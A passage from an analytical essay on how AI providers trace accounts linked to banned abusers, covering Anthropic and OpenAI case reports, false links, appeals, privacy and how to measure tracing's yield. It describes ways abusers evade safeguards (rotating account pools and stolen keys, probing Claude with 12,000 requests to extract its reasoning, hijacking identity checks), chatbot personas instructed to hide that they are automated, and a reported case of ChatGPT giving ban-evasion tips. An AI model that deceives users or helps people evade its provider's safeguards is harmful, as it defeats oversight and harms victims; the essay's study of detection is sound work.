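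Monitoring alone would have recorded this as one blocked application. Tracing uncovered the platform behind it, though mainly because the developers were less careful than their customers. Anthropic does not report how many accounts it banned, or how many other blocked biology requests its staff followed up without finding anything.

In a second biology case, the account that relayed requests for more than a dozen customers logged in through the same proxies as an account farm (a business that opens accounts in bulk) that Anthropic had already banned. A provider that keeps such login details can use an old index case to catch a new account months later. But Anthropic does not say what first drew attention to the account, so the shared proxies may only have confirmed an existing suspicion.

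### The dating-app network

The investigation of the Chinese dating-app studio covered far more activity but is harder to reconstruct. The studio ran more than 20 apps aimed at Americans. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. Paid workers were behind the rest, and they handled video calls and other tasks that the personas could not. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas generated roughly 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people.

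Anthropic does not say how it first detected the activity, but it reports that the studio's API traffic passed through a proxy server in the United States and that the personas shared a set of instructions to hide that they were automated. Some accounts belonged to the studio's employees, and many others to throwaway organisations set up to obtain access. Any of these links could have led investigators from one account to the next, though the order of the investigation is unknown.

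The server was probably a more durable link than the apps themselves. The studio had given parts of the code different names in each app to get past the checks app stores use to spot copies, but to remove the shared infrastructure, it would have had to change how the whole business ran.

Anthropic also found that the operation used models from other companies. A small model suggested replies for the paid workers, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. Anthropic could not search accounts at those companies, so it gave them the relevant details. It also sent information about the apps to Apple and Google.

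Tracing may explain only some of the bans. Most of the accounts came from Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its broader detection of account abuse often shuts such accounts down, so some would probably have been banned without any investigation of the dating apps. The employees' accounts are more likely to have been caught only through tracing, because a programmer building an app may never do anything that looks like fraud.

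### Accounts linked by what they published

OpenAI's investigators often connect accounts through posts on other websites. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a cluster of accounts it named "Trolling Stone", which defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The users were in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also in Argentina and Kazakhstan, so there was no reason to connect them by location.

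OpenAI found text from different accounts on the same Facebook pages, which posed as Argentine news outlets. Four of the six pages disclosed their managers' locations, which were Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. In October 2025, a Russian-speaking user edited an article the day before it appeared online, and another user in the cluster generated a comment that linked to it.

The Pakistani user also asked ChatGPT for help following a set of instructions for running the campaign, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day. A Russian speaker asked it to translate another set, apparently for a colleague of the Pakistani user. Together these links make coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI does not say which account it found first or how many it banned.

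Linked accounts can also span a provider's different products. In a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", a chatbot built through the API greeted Indonesian men and passed them to staff who used ChatGPT. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The cluster consisted of several ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the search began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. The people writing the posts used ChatGPT in Russian and asked it to remove signs of their origin.

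Investigators found the next links through Telegram. One operator wrote German posts for a channel called Lahme Ente, and a second designed logos for it and about 11 others. Both also produced material for the institute, and some of the channels shared the institute's posts. Investigators then examined the institute's website and found that 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. They stopped at a handful of people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute at conferences, because they could not determine how those people were connected to the operators in Russia.

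The institute rejected the accusation, arguing in a statement that other people's use of its work "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). That is a fair point about links in general, since anyone can promote a think tank, but it is less persuasive here because accounts with the institute's own name and logo posted some of the text. OpenAI's evidence that the ChatGPT users worked together is stronger than its evidence about who controlled the institute, but it needed only the first to ban the accounts.

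Following every name on the website would have produced many false links. For example, it listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she was not associated with the institute.

Even a true link can lead to someone who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a research centre whose local employees apparently believed the work was genuine. If those employees had used ChatGPT for their research, an investigator who correctly linked them to the operation would still have been wrong to treat them as propagandists.

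Investigators also have to decide when a link is too weak to follow. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that produced posts attacking American tariffs. The X accounts that published these posts led investigators to other X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Some accounts in the second group had reposted text from the first, and accounts in both groups quoted the same tweet within a few hours of each other. OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably one network.

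One of the X accounts had also shared images used by an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered that insufficient to prove a connection. This was sensible, as anyone can copy an image. Even a good link may not lead to another abusive user of the provider's own service. In this case, none of the accounts spreading the data-leak story appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI found no further ChatGPT accounts to ban by tracing them.

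### Enforcement against whole organisations

Banning accounts one at a time works poorly against a proxy service, which can replace each account it loses. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation, so that it can act against the whole organisation. It uses account metadata and irregular activity to identify proxy networks, and separate classifiers to detect distillation attempts.

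The policy makes the most sense for a network like Moonshot's. Banning ten of 5,380 accounts would barely affect the campaign and would alert the operator. If the provider mapped the network first, it could remove thousands of accounts at once.

Waiting also lets a campaign continue. Alibaba's campaign involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day if it ran for the full three months. At that rate, an extra week spent on attribution would give the company about 11 million more exchanges. Anthropic does not say how long attribution takes, but it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts once it is confident they belong to a campaign.

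Tracing also has to find all the linked accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Identifying the organisation responsible did not by itself reveal all the accounts it could use.

Investigators can also attribute too much to one company, because the company behind some of a proxy network's traffic is not necessarily behind the rest. In February, Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. All of the accounts broke the rules by giving unauthorised access to Claude, but they were not all used for the same laboratory.

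In less certain cases, Anthropic can ask a user to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans users who fail. Anthropic does not publish the share who pass, which would give a rough idea of how often such suspicions are wrong.

### One company's finding as another's index case

An account that stands alone on one service may be closely linked to abuse on another. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier abuse, apparently to run a propaganda campaign in Kenya. Anthropic investigated and found one Claude account, whose user was producing political tweets in batches of 50 and wanted them to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans.

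Anthropic could not have found that user by searching linked Claude accounts if there were no other accounts to start from. The known case was at OpenAI, and the tip gave Anthropic a starting point for tracing. Leads from other companies could also make it possible to trace some of the 400 isolated abusers in the earlier worked example.

Three other investigations began with a lead from a named outside group. OpenAI used a lead from Meta to find an account that wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI used a lead from WhatsApp to find a network of Cambodian scammers. Including the Kenyan case, three of the four leads ended with a single account, the situation in which tracing within one service is weakest.

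Public research can also provide leads for tracing accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI could search for such an address among its users without first catching any of them misusing ChatGPT.

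Companies can help each other because they see different stages of the same operation. An AI provider may see a scammer drafting messages, while WhatsApp sees those messages reach their targets. A method that works well at one stage may identify people the other company's classifiers miss.

The benefit of sharing leads is hard to measure because companies seldom report what happened to the leads they sent. After the WhatsApp case, OpenAI passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities. Anthropic published a technical identifier that the French agency's 70 fake news sites had in common, so that other companies could find them. Neither company says how many accounts anyone found as a result, or how many of the tips it received came to nothing.

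### What the case reports leave out

None of these sources gives all the information needed to judge a trace:

| Investigation | What raised the first flag | Links described | Accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, February 2026 | not given | payment methods, timing, IP addresses, request details | about 24,000 in total |
| Distillation, September 2026 | not given | proxy networks, common prompts | given for four companies, not for DeepSeek |
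| Chikungunya platform | one blocked request | resellers, relay networks | not given |
| Dating apps | not given | proxy server, instructions, employees | not given |
| Russian drone software | an internal investigation | not given | 9 |
| Kenyan propaganda | tip from OpenAI | not given | 1 |
| "Trolling Stone" | not given | Facebook pages, articles, shared instructions | not given |
| Burke Institute | AI-generated posts | Telegram channels, website | not given |
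| American tariffs | not given | reposts and quotes on X | not given |
| Cambodian scam network | lead from WhatsApp | not given | not given |

No row includes the number of linked accounts that reviewers checked and cleared. The yield for Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would be about 90% if Anthropic had reviewed 6,000 accounts to find them, but only 1% if it had reviewed 538,000. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the yield or compare it with the ordinary review queue's.

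The published cases are also successes that the providers chose to report. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical misuse. Investigators who followed a shared IP address to 40 innocent customers would have no case to publish. As with the 832 accounts banned for hacking, the published cases show what some abusers do but not how common each kind of misuse is.

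Even when providers say how a case began, the description can be vague. Two of Anthropic's nine cases of influence operations began with outside tips. The company attributes the other seven to its own detections or investigations, which may not have involved tracing.

The Russian drone case comes closest to showing how much tracing finds. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team of freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work. If the search started from the account with the drone software, which seems likely, tracing found the other eight accounts but no more weapons work.

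All nine accounts belonged to the same group, so the links were correct. In the earlier formula, q was high but p1 was low. But Anthropic bars users in Russia, and the group had used rented servers abroad to get around that rule. So the yield among the eight linked accounts was zero if a case means weapons development, and probably 100% if it means any violation that justifies a ban.

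## Missed links, false links and abusers who adapt

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but did not know the attacker had a second one.

### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the first account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. The company already had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

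O'Leary does not explain why the system missed the account or when the attacker opened it. The date matters because a search for linked accounts on the day of the ban would have missed any account opened later. To catch a returning user, a provider has to keep comparing new accounts with old bans, much as the Vietnamese tuberculosis trial screened households more than once. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to answer questions about the second account, and that the account's contents were still not public in April.

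The late discovery suggests that the attacker's name led OpenAI to the account. Dupré, in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, concludes that the attacker had used their real name on it. That is plausible, but the name could also have led OpenAI to an email address or another clue. If both accounts had the same unusual name, comparing names in 2025 might have been enough to link them, but a common name would have matched thousands of other people.

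Seven families who sued OpenAI in April 2026 allege that the attacker had no safeguards to evade, because OpenAI told people with deactivated accounts on its help page that they could register again immediately with a different email address. The passage Dupré quotes refers to waiting 30 days after an account's "deletion", so OpenAI may have written it for people who had closed their own accounts. According to the suit, though, the help page was about deactivated accounts. OpenAI declined to comment to Mother Jones on specific allegations.

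Another 30 complaints followed in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that officials responsible for public relations overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegation. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) repeats a magazine's claim that ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

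OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to prioritize the most dangerous ones, and to review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence. Prioritizing dangerous users makes sense, because even a weak link to someone banned for discussing gun violence can be worth reviewing.

OpenAI had also loosened its rules for contacting the police, and O'Leary writes that the company would report the first account if it discovered it today. That change may matter more than better tracing, because a report would have given the police a reason to look at the attacker even if no one had found the second account.

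One case cannot show how often OpenAI's system fails. A provider can count the returning users it recognises, but the ones it misses look like new customers.

### Operators with accounts in reserve

The Tumbler Ridge attacker had at least two accounts, while Alibaba's distillation campaign had thousands. The campaign switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic reports that the first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and relays through home internet connections, each of which makes it harder for reviewers to link accounts.

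But switching pools can create a new link, because it is hard to hide millions of exchanges a day moving to new accounts. A provider could look for accounts that become busy just after it bans a group of others, especially if they send the same kinds of request. This would work poorly against a small operator, whose few hundred messages a day would not stand out among everyone else's. Anthropic does not say how it found the second pool.

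If abusers hide their links, tracing finds fewer of them for the same amount of work. In the earlier worked example, tracing caught 70% of the unflagged accounts in the clusters it reached, or 148 abusers, with a yield of 13%. If the operators hid their links better and tracing caught only 20%, it would find 42. Reviewers would still have 1,000 false links to check, so the yield would fall to about 4%, and they would find more abusers per account reviewed in a classifier's queue where 5% of accounts were abusive.

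Tracing can start to miss more accounts without its yield falling, so the provider may not notice. Suppose 20 operators have ten accounts each. Ten of them use one payment card for all their accounts, and the other ten leave no links. If monitoring flags one account from each operator, tracing finds 90 of the remaining 180. Then five of the operators who shared a card across accounts switch to separate cards, and tracing finds only 45. Almost every link that reviewers follow still leads to an abuser, so the yield stays high, but the share of remaining accounts found has dropped from 50% to 25%.

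Abusers adapt to monitoring too. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to learn which ones would make Claude reveal its reasoning. It then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of that model's safeguards. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they judged less well protected.

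Changing identity is often easier than changing behaviour. A scammer can escape tracing by sending the same messages from an account with a new card and email address, but has to write different messages to get past a classifier, and these may work less well on victims.

### The price of a new identity

A ban costs an abuser little if a replacement account is cheap. Suppose a new identity costs $2 and an account lasts 20 days before the provider bans it, so the abuser pays 10 cents a day. If better monitoring shortens the account's life to two days, the cost rises to $1 a day. If an identity check also raises the price of an identity to $20, the cost rises to $10 a day. Faster detection and more expensive identities therefore multiply each other's effect.

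Free accounts leave no payment card to trace. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek into an API for other programs. The projects contained 1,588 routes to a model, and 304 of these (19.1%) could choose or rotate between accounts, which lets an operator use several free allowances. Operators can therefore do this without writing their own software, but they must still supply the accounts, so the 19.1% figure does not measure how many people do it. Most of the projects (93.0%) were created in 2026, although some older ones may have disappeared before the study.

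Providers can make new identities harder to obtain by limiting how many accounts one card or device can support. According to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), a page from the consultancy ctsd, OpenAI has reportedly done this for paid ChatGPT subscriptions. Signing out of one account does not make room for another. The reported aim is to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions to get more usage. OpenAI has not published the limits.

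Such a limit uses the same links as tracing, including the false ones, but applies them before the extra account can do any harm. A small company that pays for its employees' subscriptions with one card might reach the limit without breaking any other rule, and so might a family that shares one computer.

Identity documents are harder to replace than payment cards, but some criminals can get past identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that stockpiled verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The group also tricked people into completing real identity checks and then took over the verified sessions. If criminals did this at an AI provider, the identity on file would belong to a victim.

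Identity checks are therefore likely to work best against one person who comes back under their own name, and less well against an organisation that can buy or steal hundreds of identities.

### People who avoid contact tracers

An abuser who expects to be traced can open a new account the same afternoon. Malaria parasites don't move to another house to avoid a testing team, and although they can evolve to escape a test, that takes many generations.

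However, people who carry an infection can hide. Stigma may have kept tuberculosis patients in Ho Chi Minh City from naming their contacts, and health workers in Zambia never reached more than a fifth of the people HIV patients had named. In Odessa, some paid volunteers took part more than once, so staff had to recognise people who came back as somebody new.

Someone who avoids an HIV test loses the chance of treatment, so a considerate health worker can often persuade them to take one, but an abuser has nothing to gain from being found. Most patients also have no way to practise evading tracers, while an operator with 1,000 accounts can see which ones survive each round of bans. The yields in medical programmes therefore probably overstate how well tracing would work on abusers who know that a provider follows links.

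### Requests from people who never opened the account

Proxy services cause false links because the person who controls an account may not have written its requests. An investigator who attributed everything in Alibaba's accounts to Alibaba would also have blamed it for requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic found that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model, so some of the people behind the requests did not know they were using Claude. One of these customers was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. Another, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. Both requests arrived through accounts that Moonshot used, but this is not evidence that the two customers were connected.

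DeepSeek did the same to some of its customers, including engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force and an employee of a Chinese technology company who was analysing internal documents.

Anthropic was right to ban the accounts in these networks, all of which gave unauthorised access to Claude. The danger is in treating the networks' customers as suspects too. The engineer might also have a personal account with another AI provider. If Anthropic told that provider the engineer was part of the Moonshot network, the provider might ban someone who had only paid for a chatbot.

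Searching for names in the requests would create more false links. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude, and these contained the names and contact details of hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. These people had used Xiaomi's models, and Anthropic had no reason to suspect them.

A reseller's customers can also be its victims. One group sold what it called discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. A stranger's abuse could then appear under a customer's real account.

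### Stolen keys

In one case that Anthropic describes, hackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, an activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

A reviewer who found the attacks and followed the payment card on the account would reach the victim's other accounts. Those links would be true, because the same company owns all the accounts, but none would lead to the thief.

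When an account is misused through a stolen key, reviewers would do better to trace something that came from the thief, such as the server that sent the requests or the instructions given to the model. These could lead to other stolen keys that the same thief has. The owners of those keys need new keys and a warning, and banning them would punish them for having been robbed.

### Shared addresses and shared software

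The internet's older and still common addressing system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people online. Many mobile and home internet companies therefore assign the same address to several customers. Each address has about 65,000 numbered ports, which keep connections separate. If a company reserves 1,000 ports for each customer, about 64 customers can share an address.

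The number of people who share an address determines how much the link is worth. Suppose a banned user has one other account on the same address, and everyone else there is innocent:

| Accounts on the address, including the banned one | Chance that a given linked account is the banned user's |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 64 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% |

A link through an IP address that only a few accounts share deserves an immediate review, while a link through an address that many accounts share is practically worthless. A provider can count the accounts on each address from its own login records, so it has no reason to treat the two alike. It should also check that the accounts used the address at about the same time, because internet companies reassign addresses between customers.

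Shared software can also create false links. Hou and colleagues found 1,828 code changes that appeared in more than one project, spread across 90 of the 513 projects. Ten projects received 89.0% of all the stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects that interest them. Two strangers who download the same program may well send a provider similar requests. A distinctive way of working is good evidence of a common operator only if the software behind it is not public.

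Even when two accounts belong to one person, the service may permit it. Of the 62 AI services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine, 35 restricted either the use of several accounts or repeated claims to free allowances, and the other 27 restricted neither.

### How many innocent users a link alone would ban

A matching program can be extremely accurate for each pair of accounts and still produce many false links, because it compares every banned account with every other account. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts. (ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.) It has banned 1,000 accounts, each belonging to a different operator, and each operator has nine more accounts, all of them abusive. The program finds all nine, but it also wrongly matches some unrelated accounts:

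| Chance of wrongly matching two unrelated accounts | False links per banned account | Share of links that are true | Innocent accounts banned if a link is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 8% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 47% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 99% | 100 |

In every row, the program correctly identifies 9,000 abusive accounts. With an error rate of one in a million, it would also ban 11 innocent users for each abuser.

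False links make up a larger share of the results when banned users have few other accounts. If each banned user had only one other account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker may have had, an error rate of one in 100 million would produce as many false links as true ones. If the banned users had no other accounts, every link would be false.

A provider can reduce false links by requiring more than one link between accounts. If one unrelated account in 10,000 shares a network address with the banned user and one in 100,000 shares a device, only one in a billion should share both, provided the two are independent. Often they aren't. People who live together may share an address, a computer and a payment card, so an account can match on all three and still belong to someone else.

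Human review prevents most wrongful bans. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the program would link 19,000 accounts, of which 9,000 are abusive and 10,000 innocent. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly ban 2% of the innocent ones. They would catch 8,100 abusers and ban 200 innocent users. Compared with banning every linked account, this would let 900 abusers escape but spare 9,800 innocent users. At five minutes per account, the review would take about 1,600 hours.

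Those hours would be well spent, because nearly half of the accounts on the list are abusive, a far higher share than in most review queues. A link too weak to justify a ban can still be a good reason to review an account next.

The best objection to reviewing first is that a large network can do a lot of damage in the meantime. To limit that damage, a provider could slow the linked accounts down or ask their owners to prove their identity while reviewers work through the list. Both measures are easy to undo if a link turns out to be false.

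A banned user who returns is a harder case. If the ban forbids new accounts, the new account breaks the rules even if every conversation on it is harmless. Reviewers have to decide whether it belongs to the banned person. An identity check is better suited to this than reading the conversations, which may not help.

### Appeals and reversed bans

A wrongly banned user can lose saved work as well as access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports of account closures on 7 November 2026, including $200-a-month subscriptions. Some users said they could no longer reach their saved chats.

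A ban based on a false link is hard to appeal. Unlike someone accused of writing phishing emails, who can explain their own conversations, a user banned because of a stranger's behaviour may have no idea what to explain. If the provider reveals which link it relied on, real abusers learn what to change next time. But it could at least tell users that they were banned for a connection to another account, and let them respond with proof of identity.

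Published reversal rates are a poor measure of this kind of mistake. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 had rested on a link alone, and half of those were wrong, 57,000 users would have been wrongly banned. If they appealed at the same rate as everyone else, about 3.5%, they would account for only about 2,000 of the 42,000 reversals. Innocent users probably appeal more often than that, but the total would still not separate false links from other mistakes.

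Companies may also restore accounts without an appeal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user claims that after one wave of mistaken bans, OpenAI restored the accounts of everyone who had not appealed, but not those of people whose appeals it had already rejected. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, a count of successful appeals would have missed nearly all of the mistakes in that wave.

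A reversal also doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI deactivated a man's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". His former girlfriend, who is suing the company under the name Jane Doe, alleges that he used ChatGPT to harass her. Her declaration, *Doe OpenAI Doe Declaration and Exhibits A G 4.10.2026* (Doe, 2026), states that OpenAI upheld the ban, then reversed it a day later. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, her complaint alleges that a safety team member reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and decided that the suspension was a mistake.

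If the allegation is true, a correct ban was recorded as an error. Doe also asked the court to order OpenAI to ensure that the man had not opened new accounts, according to *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026). To comply, OpenAI would need the kind of system that failed to find the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### Privacy

Reviewing linked accounts means reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. At an error rate of one in 10 million, reviewers would open ten innocent users' accounts for every banned account they traced. They can limit the intrusion by comparing registration and payment details first, and opening conversations only if those details support the link. A program could also check the conversations for signs of abuse before a person reads them.

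Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to use personal data, but companies must use only the data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A ban is unlikely to have such an effect on someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, but a freelancer who relies on it for daily work has a better argument. Having a person review each linked account before banning it reduces both this legal risk and the number of mistakes.

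A provider that erased everything it knew about a banned user would not recognise that person if they returned a month later. It could instead keep only a scrambled version of the email address or card number, which is enough to detect an exact match and reveals less if stolen. This is still personal data under European law, so the provider has to decide how long it can justify keeping it after a ban. Two years may be reasonable for someone who discussed a shooting, but is hard to defend for someone whose only link to abuse was a shared network address.

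## How a provider could measure the difference

The published cases cannot show whether a review is better spent on tracing linked accounts or on monitoring everyone, but a provider could find out using data from its own accounts.

### A test with 3,000 reviews

Suppose a provider sets aside 3,000 reviews. For each one, it chooses at random whether to draw the account from those linked to recent index cases, from the classifier's queue or from the whole user base. The queue accounts should be the highest-scoring ones that the regular reviewers will not reach, since tracing would displace those reviews. The linked accounts should also exclude any that the regular reviewers will reach.

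Reviewers should first judge each account without knowing which group it came from, so that a link to a banned account cannot influence their verdict. But some abuse is visible only across accounts, like the distillation prompts that looked harmless one at a time, so reviewers could then see the links and record a second verdict. If most of the linked accounts look abusive only after reviewers see the links, the provider should check whether the links revealed real coordination or just made reviewers suspicious.

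The provider also has to define abuse before the test starts, since the yield in the Russian drone case depended entirely on the definition.

The number of reviews needed depends on how far apart the yields are. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need:

| True yield of tracing | True yield of the queue | Reviews needed in each group |
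|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5% | about 200 |
| 13% | 10% | about 1,800 |
| 6% | 5% | about 8,100 |

Splitting 3,000 reviews equally between the two methods would easily settle the first comparison but not the other two. If the yields are as close as 6% and 5%, though, choosing the wrong method would matter little.

These numbers are based on treating each account as a separate piece of evidence. Twenty accounts linked to one index case may all belong to the same scammer, so they provide less evidence than 20 accounts linked to 20 different index cases. The provider should sample only one or two accounts from each group of linked accounts, then give more weight to those from larger groups.

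Simply counting abusers can favour the wrong method. Suppose 1,000 linked accounts include 130 spammers, while 1,000 queue accounts include 90 spammers and ten people writing malware. Tracing found more abusers, but if one malware writer counts as much as 20 spammers, the queue scores 290 and tracing scores 130. The provider should set these weights in advance and report the unweighted counts too, since the weights are a matter of judgement. It should also record how many innocent accounts reviewers opened (870 for tracing and 900 for the queue) and how long the reviews took.

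This test measures yield, not the harm each method prevents. To measure harm, the provider could randomly choose half of its index cases to trace immediately, trace the other half three weeks later, and compare how much abuse the linked accounts committed during those three weeks. With a longer delay, the provider could lose evidence because many conversations are deleted after 30 days. The provider should exclude the most dangerous cases, such as suspected weapons development, and trace them immediately.

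### How large a random sample has to be

The provider would instead use the random group to estimate how much abuse exists in total. A thousand reviews are far too few for that. If 0.1% of accounts are abusive, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no abusers.

If one account in 1,000 is abusive, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten abusers. If reviewers find ten, the 95% confidence interval for a provider with a million accounts is roughly 480 to 1,840 abusers. Narrowing the margin of error to about 20% either way takes about 96,000 reviews, or 8,000 hours at five minutes each.

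The provider can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from suspicious accounts and correcting for it afterwards. If one account is ten times as likely to enter the sample as another, it counts for a tenth as much in the estimate.

Suppose the classifier gives raised scores to 50,000 of the million accounts, and these include 800 of the 1,000 abusers. Reviewers check 3,000 of these accounts and 7,000 of the rest. They can expect to find 48 abusers in the first group, each representing about 17 abusers, and one or two in the second, each representing about 136. On average the estimate is still 1,000, but its standard error, a measure of how much it varies from sample to sample, falls from about 316 to about 200. A simple random sample would need about 25,000 accounts to do as well.

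But reviewing too many suspicious accounts and too few others makes the estimate less precise. If reviewers checked 9,500 suspicious accounts and only 500 others, the standard error would rise to about 620, because each abuser found among the 500 would add 1,900 to the estimate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this method every day. Posts with many views and high risk scores are more likely to be sampled. Using the scores found six to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it also made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Without the scores, getting an interval that narrow would take more than three times as many labels. Raising the scores to the fourth power, so that the riskiest posts dominated the sample, made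 the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain scores.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check a random subset. An AI provider could do the same, and its staff would also read fewer innocent users' conversations. The labelling model should differ from the classifier being tested, or both may miss the same abuse.

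When abuse is rare, wrongly labeling even a small share of innocent accounts as abusive makes random checks look better than they are compared with tracing. If reviewers make this mistake with one innocent account in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 accounts that contains ten real abusers will also produce about ten false ones, doubling the estimate. The same error rate would raise a 13% yield among linked accounts by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

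Dobi and colleagues give a correction. If reviewers recognise a share r of abusive accounts and wrongly label a share f of innocent ones, then:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

With r at 90%, f at 0.1% and a measured rate of 0.19%, the true rate is 0.1%. Estimating f that precisely requires carefully checking thousands of accounts. It is easier to have a second person check the 20 or so accounts that reviewers labelled abusive, though this will not find abusers the reviewers missed.

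### Prevalence figures from social platforms

Meta and YouTube already publish estimates of the abuse they fail to stop. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company samples views of posts on Facebook and Instagram, and reviewers decide whether each post breaks the rules. Meta counts views because a post does more harm when more people see it. For fake accounts, it samples active users instead. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam.

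The Meta figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and, for fake accounts, from a report Meta filed under the EU's disinformation code. The YouTube figure is much older and comes from YouTube's announcement of the measure (2021).

| What the estimate covers | Period | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook views of adult nudity and sexual activity | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
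| Facebook views of violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram views of violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Fake accounts among Facebook's daily users | October–December 2025 | about 5% |
| YouTube views of videos that break its rules | October–December 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |

The NZ Herald reported that YouTube's rate had fallen from 0.63–0.72% three years earlier, and that the company would not disclose the total number of views.

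Counts of removals cannot replace these estimates. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, while its estimate of the share that remained rose from 4% to 5%. A high rate of automatic detection can mislead too. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before users reported it, but acknowledged that this "doesn’t tell us what we are missing".

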